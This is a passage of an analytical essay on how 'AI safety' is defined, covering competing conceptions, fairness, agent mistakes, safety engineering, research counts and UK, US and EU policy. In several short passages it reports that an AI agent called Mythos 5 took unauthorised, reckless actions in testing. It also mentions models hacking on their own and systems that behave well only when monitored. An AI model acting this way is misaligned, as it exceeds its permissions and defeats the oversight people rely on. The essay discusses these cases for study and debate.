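Structural risks fit Christiano's definition of AI safety, but they aren't among the five problems listed alongside control. The omission matters because those problems lead people to look at a particular user, attacker or system. In the 20-clinic example, competition would still cause most of the leaks even if every assistant followed its instructions and every clerk were honest.

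Monitoring and assurance are missing for a different reason: Christiano's scheme sorts problems, and these are kinds of work. The same monitor might catch a malicious user, an assistant obeying a planted instruction, and a model that has started hacking on its own. Because this work doesn't belong to any one problem, dividing the field by problem may leave it as nobody's main responsibility.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that operators monitoring AI systems may start ignoring alarms if too many are false. They suggest testing detectors by planting hidden behaviours in models. A detector could still fail on a system that behaves well only when it is being watched, much as Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits only during tests.

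A system can be safe without anyone having good evidence that it is. Suppose the clinic's assistant would never leak a record, but its developer can't show this. The clinic would have to choose between accepting a risk it couldn't estimate and giving up a useful tool. Assurance would help the clinic decide without changing the assistant's behaviour.

Fairness is the third omission. Suppose a bank's model wrongly rejects 4% of good loan applicants from a majority group and 14% from a minority that makes up a tenth of good applicants. The overall error rate is

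0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%.

A bank that looked only at average reliability could miss the difference. If the bank didn't care about the difference, the model might be doing exactly what the bank, its operator, wanted, so this would not be a failure of alignment under Christiano's 2018 definition either.

The schemes differ on where fairness belongs. Amodei and colleagues list it as a related problem. Hendrycks and colleagues leave fairness research out of their agenda but include fairness among the values an aligned system should learn. Shah and colleagues count bias against minority applicants as misalignment, provided the developer would not endorse it. They say a system "knows" about a harmful influence on its output if that influence is present in the model or its training, even when the model can't put it into words.

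### Mistakes by systems that act alone

Shah and colleagues describe four areas of risk but concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They set structural risks aside because each tends to need its own solution, often new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't create alone. This is a reason for others to work on structural risks, and it doesn't imply that the risks are small. Better alignment methods could still help with them, since a regulator can require a model to follow a standard only if developers know how to train it to do so.

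Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because they think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, which they define as harm on the scale of humanity. A mistake involves no adversary searching for a weakness, so ordinary safety engineering should work about as well as it does against human error. Mistakes should also become rarer as systems become more capable. Shah and colleagues make exceptions for research that might accidentally create a dangerous technology and for military uses, where competition could push people to deploy AI despite the stakes.

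The argument is weaker for systems that act alone, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. An agent may lack information that a person would have. For example, doctors often share important facts in conversation, so an agent that reads only the written records may make a bad decision. An agent that works on one small part of a job may also overlook the purpose of the whole job.

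Their definitions also leave out an agent that makes hundreds of small, innocent errors overnight. A mistake must come from a short sequence of outputs, so these errors don't qualify. They also happen too quickly to be a structural risk, which must develop slowly enough to leave plenty of time to counteract it. Agents can take that many actions in a single run, as Mythos 5 did.

More capable agents can also cause more accidents by making many more decisions, even if each decision is safer. Suppose a person makes 100 decisions a day that could cause a serious accident, and gets one in 100 million of them disastrously wrong. That person will cause an accident about once every 2,700 years on average. If 10,000 agents each make 1,000 such decisions a day and make errors one-tenth as often, together they will cause an accident about every 100 days.

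Shah and colleagues recommend a "shield", a separate system that checks each action before the agent carries it out. If a shield caught 99% of the disastrous decisions in this example, the average time between accidents would rise to about 27 years. They also recommend keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes and introducing it in stages, as companies have done with self-driving cars.

These precautions work only if people maintain them, as the open connection in the Anthropic incidents showed. None of those incidents came close to harming humanity, so they don't refute the decision to prioritize misuse and misalignment in a paper about severe harm. But a clinic or an electricity company has to prevent much smaller disasters, and if it uses an agent that acts without approval, mistakes may be the main thing it has to plan for.

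## What counts as AI safety, and what depends on the answer

The 2016 definition describes AI safety as reducing the risks posed by AI, especially powerful AI. This leaves the outer boundary of the field vague. Without the last three words, the definition covers both a bank's model that turns down good applicants and a system that escapes human control. Someone who stresses those words may consider the bank's model outside the field. The choice of boundary influences which projects get money, which conferences accept them and which experts governments consult.

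### Three conceptions

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three definitions of AI safety. Under the Safety Conception, which they defend, a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, entirely or mainly, to catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes only projects that use the techniques of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each is.

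The table applies these definitions to some invented projects.

| Project | Safety | Catastrophic | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting how often a clinic's assistant misdirects records | In | Out | In |
| Working out whether very capable agents would tend to seek power | In | In | Out |
| Designing a licence for companies that train the largest models | In | In | Out |
| Making today's models harder to jailbreak | In | In only if it helps with future catastrophes | In |
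| Asking what gives a government the right to let AI decide visa cases | Out | Out | Out |

As the last row shows, even Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition excludes questions about power and legitimacy, justice for people AI has already harmed, and work on using AI to make life better, unless the work also aims to reduce harm.

Many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think these researchers often talk as if the field were narrower. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues defined machine learning safety research as work to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Other writers use "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably. Such usage makes bias, misinformation and privacy seem to fall outside the field.

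### Two tests for a definition

According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, a good definition of AI safety should explain why the established research topics belong to one field, and it should help reduce the harm AI causes. A definition can reduce harm only indirectly, through the decisions of funders, editors and lawmakers who rely on it.

On the first test, they argue that the Catastrophic Conception separates work that belongs together. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods don't depend on the size of the harm. A language model can write both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training data contained both. The Engineering Conception, by contrast, excludes the question of whether capable agents would seek power, which is central to the field but isn't an engineering question.

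For the second test, they imagine three research communities. One chooses projects only by how much harm it expects them to prevent. Another considers only future catastrophes, and a third considers only engineering. The two restricted communities will sometimes pass over a better project because it falls outside their restriction, so they would probably prevent less harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a narrow definition rewards researchers for how they describe their work. Two teams could run the same experiment on a current model, and only the team that promised lessons for future systems would count as doing safety research. Companies could also talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules for the products they sell now.

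One worry is that work on catastrophes would lose out. They reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevents more harm than the alternatives, which they doubt, the unrestricted community will still fund it.

The argument from the three communities shows that a community that always picks the best project will do at least as well as one that can't, but adopting a broad definition doesn't enable a community to identify the best project. Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects. The first will correct a hospital's triage tool and save 20 lives. The second is estimated to lower the probability of a disaster that would kill a million people by one in 10,000, which would save 100 lives on average. If that estimate is ten times too high, the second project would save only 10 lives on average, and the funder should choose the first. Nobody can currently estimate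 such probabilities to within a factor of ten, so a committee may fund what it is used to funding, however it defines AI safety. Two specialised funds wouldn't have to compare these projects, but somebody would still have to divide the money between the funds.

Defining AI safety broadly also has drawbacks. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to widen in meaning over time. "Bullying", for instance, once meant deliberate and repeated aggression among children, and now includes adults shunning a colleague. Fearnley and Habli start from the usual meaning of "safety" in safety science, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that people discussing AI now also use the word for different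 kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and existential risk, and for milder harms, such as a chatbot's effect on its users' mood.

Existential risk is an odd item on that list, since human extinction would be harm to health on any definition. Fearnley and Habli give a better example in the loss of human agency, which researchers often count as an existential risk even if nobody dies.

They don't say whether the widening is good or bad overall. It encourages developers to look for harms that engineers used to miss, and it forces people to say which harms they mean. But it can make the word "safety" useless. They quote John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti argued similarly that nobody expects the US agency that protects workers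 from physical injury to prevent discrimination or find new jobs for people who have been laid off.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini could reply that their definition has limits, but "harm" is a broad term, since almost any bad outcome harms somebody. If it covers misdirected records, patients' low moods and an unfair waiting list, then calling the assistant "safe" tells the clinic's owner very little. The owner needs to know which of these problems the developer tested for. Fearnley and Habli recommend that researchers and policymakers state their own definitions, which would help under any of the three conceptions.

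### The case for a field about catastrophe

People can want a field centred on catastrophe and still think that other harms matter. Richard Ngo, whom Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, starts from the possibility of autonomous systems that are much more intelligent than people and have goals that conflict with human ones. If such systems took control, humanity might permanently lose the ability to shape its own future. An irreversible harm deserves specialists who work on it before it happens. Companies also have some commercial reason to fix mistakes that their customers notice, and less reason to reduce a risk that they share with everyone else. The argument about commercial incentives is weaker for harms such as discrimination, which customers may not notice and which may be profitable.

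Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, replies to two further arguments for this kind of focus. To the argument that fixes for today's systems won't work on superintelligence, Kasirzadeh answers that safety engineering has always developed gradually, as when simple inspections of early aircraft grew into strict rules after decades of learning from failures. To the argument that talk of extinction attracts attention and money to critical problems, Kasirzadeh accepts that focus has value unless it crowds out other research or erodes public trust, and suggests that visible short-term benefits could sustain support for work on long-term risks.

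The comparison with aircraft fails in the case that worries Ngo, an irreversible loss of control. Investigators can learn from a plane crash because the rest of the world survives it, but after an irreversible loss of control nobody would be in a position to improve the rules. The comparison works better if dangerous behaviour appears first on a small scale, as it did in the break-ins of 2026. Those incidents also make it harder to define the field by future systems, since researchers who care only about loss of control now have real cases to study.

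### The engineering meaning of safety

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, object on engineering grounds to how the meaning of "safety" has changed. They write mainly about military uses. They argue that in older engineering fields, making a system safe means preventing it from affecting its surroundings in hazardous ways, which depends on properties such as reliability, robustness and availability. AI companies and safety organisations now use the word to mean alignment, or tests of what a model can do, a change Khlaaf and Myers West call "safety revisionism".

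Khlaaf and Myers West object partly to who decides how much danger is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the analysis of nuclear risk, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered comparable to the risks people accept in ordinary life. He thought experts in a democracy should measure risks and let society choose the limit. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI developers now both measure the risks and choose the limits, and justify loose limits by appealing to an arms race with China.

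Engineers can express a limit as a safety integrity level. At level 1, the lowest, a protective function fails in 1% to 10% of the cases where it is needed, and at level 4 it fails in 0.001% to 0.01%. The reminder to Mythos 5 worked in at most 90% of replays, which would only just reach level 1.

A limit also has to refer to a particular use. Suppose the clinic decides it can tolerate one misdirected record per 100,000 emails. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant meets this limit, its developer would need about 300,000 test emails with no misdirected records, and the emails would have to resemble the clinic's real mail. A good score on a general alignment test couldn't replace this testing. Khlaaf and Myers West compare general tests to certifying a "generic" vehicle without saying whether it will fly or drive.

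Khlaaf and Myers West find the same problem in "safety cases". Traditionally, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined setting. The safety target is set first, and the case shows that the system meets it. They say Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reverses this by using a safety case to set the target. Other developers promise that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe" without saying what probability they would accept or what counts as a catastrophe. Officials may then recognise the term and approve a system that has never met the standard it traditionally implies.

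This criticism of general tests and undefined promises is convincing, but the attempt to keep alignment out of safety is less so. Khlaaf and Myers West dismiss much of the concern about AI systems' intentions as speculative, yet they also say that safety covers hazards that arise from a system's intent. By that standard, Mythos 5's recklessness was a hazard, and Anthropic was trying to measure how often it occurred when it ran the replays. Engineers' usual methods may not be enough for such hazards, though, because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, traditional safety engineering has no equivalent of harm from autonomous agents.

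### What researchers study

The most careful count of the older literature supports the broad view. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research on 1 November 2023 and followed references from 11 influential papers. This produced 2,783 papers, of which 383 survived their screening. They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types, listed here from the most common to the least:

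1. noise and outliers in the data
2. lack of monitoring
3. system misspecification, meaning a misunderstanding of what the system is for or what it needs to do
4. lack of control enforcement, which includes goals that conflict with human preferences
5. unsafe exploration, when an agent tries something harmful while learning
6. adversarial attacks
7. distributions that change over time
8. undesirable behaviour, such as resisting correction or bypassing the reward

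The few papers on existential risk fall into the last group. Kasirzadeh adds that roughly two-thirds of the 383 papers propose or test concrete ways to reduce risk, and that very few deal explicitly with extinction.

The sample favours some topics over others, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh partly acknowledge. One of their search terms was "robust", which finds many papers on noisy data, although they then removed papers that didn't give a need for safe AI as a motivation. They left out forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which host much of the discussion of catastrophic risk. The search also ended before most of the recent growth in the field.

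A newer count produced very different results. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, and found 2,328 safety papers. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't yet include the last of that year's three conferences.

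| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that is hard to check) | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven other topics | 267 | 11% |

Only nine of the papers were about control in the later sense, and three were about biological risks. Much of the work on these topics appears in reports and blog posts rather than at conferences, so these counts are a poor measure of how much of it exists.

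The two counts differ partly because the field changed and partly because they use different definitions. The conference study classified reliability and fairness separately, so it might not include a paper on noisy data that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would have counted. Neither count can settle what AI safety is, because each depends on a definition chosen beforehand. But they are relevant to the complaint about "safety revisionism". The researchers whose work Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed had not abandoned reliability or robustness, so Khlaaf and Myers West's description fits company frameworks better than it fits the academic literature up to 2023.

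In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which suggests that most don't share the fear of extinction common in headlines. But AI researchers in general are not the same group as safety researchers.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45% were only about safety, 46% only about ethics, and 9.5% mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group, more than chance would explain. Yet 51% of those authors had published work that matched both safety and ethics keywords. Many researchers may therefore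 be more willing to work on both subjects than to collaborate with someone from the other group, though a single stray keyword was enough to classify a paper as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller trace the separation to critics' complaints that safety research diverts money and attention from people whom AI is already harming, and that ethics research makes calls for justice or inclusion that are often too vague for an engineer to act on. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, identify four ways of handling such tensions: confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and "critical bridging". Harding and Kirk-Giannini want something close to critical bridging, with shared conferences and no separate "ethics" and "safety" teams inside AI companies. Coexistence would be easier to arrange, but neither group would be clearly responsible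 for problems that belong to both, such as a monitor that works badly in some languages.

### Institutes, laws and companies

Official uses of the term don't follow any one conception. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, reports that the UK government has interpreted AI safety as preventing and mitigating harm from AI, "whether accidental or deliberate". This interpretation is close to the Safety Conception and clearly includes misuse. The government's own institute has the narrower main task of testing new models for harmful capabilities before and after release.

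In 2025 the government renamed that body from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Fearnley and Habli note that the institute had previously described biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy as relevant to safety. "Security" suggests a focus on attackers and serious threats, and a researcher who studies bias might reasonably conclude that the institute is no longer the place to apply. But the institute's work is also broader than its new name suggests. It still tests safeguards against misuse, and it ran the test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions with no attacker involved. The United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name that year, and the institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

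Legislators don't always start with the largest harms. According to Rough, the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about harm from illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used the power by October. The governing party had also promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a law to create them. A researcher who holds the Catastrophic Conception would say that Parliament has so far legislated on the wrong subject, while one who holds the Safety Conception could welcome the Act and still ask for a law on the most powerful models.

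The EU's AI Act illustrates the spread to less severe harms that Fearnley and Habli describe. They cite its ban on certain systems that manipulate people or exploit their age or disability in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The Act doesn't define psychological harm precisely, so regulators and courts will have to decide how severe it must be to count.

Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, sees a less welcome change in the same law. In the 2021 draft, "safety" mostly meant the safety of people and appeared beside their health and fundamental rights. By December 2023 the European Parliament was announcing a deal to ensure that "AI in Europe is safe", which makes safety a property of the technology. Comparing a draft law with a press release provides only weak evidence that the law itself changed. The underlying worry is more substantial, because a company could call its hiring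 software safe if it works as designed and resists hackers, even though it rejects women for undisclosed reasons. An applicant who doesn't know the reason can't easily complain. Under the Safety Conception, the discrimination would count as an AI safety problem, but adopting that definition wouldn't by itself require the company to explain its decisions.

The boundary with security is also disputed. *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026), published by TIME in October, reported that the two communities were clashing over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe. Shared vocabulary can hide such disagreements. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that a red team in cybersecurity stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it, whereas in AI the term has come to mean probing a model for harmful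 outputs. A company could do well in the AI exercise and badly in the cybersecurity one, which is designed to find lapses such as OpenAI's response to the alert about its agents in June 2026.
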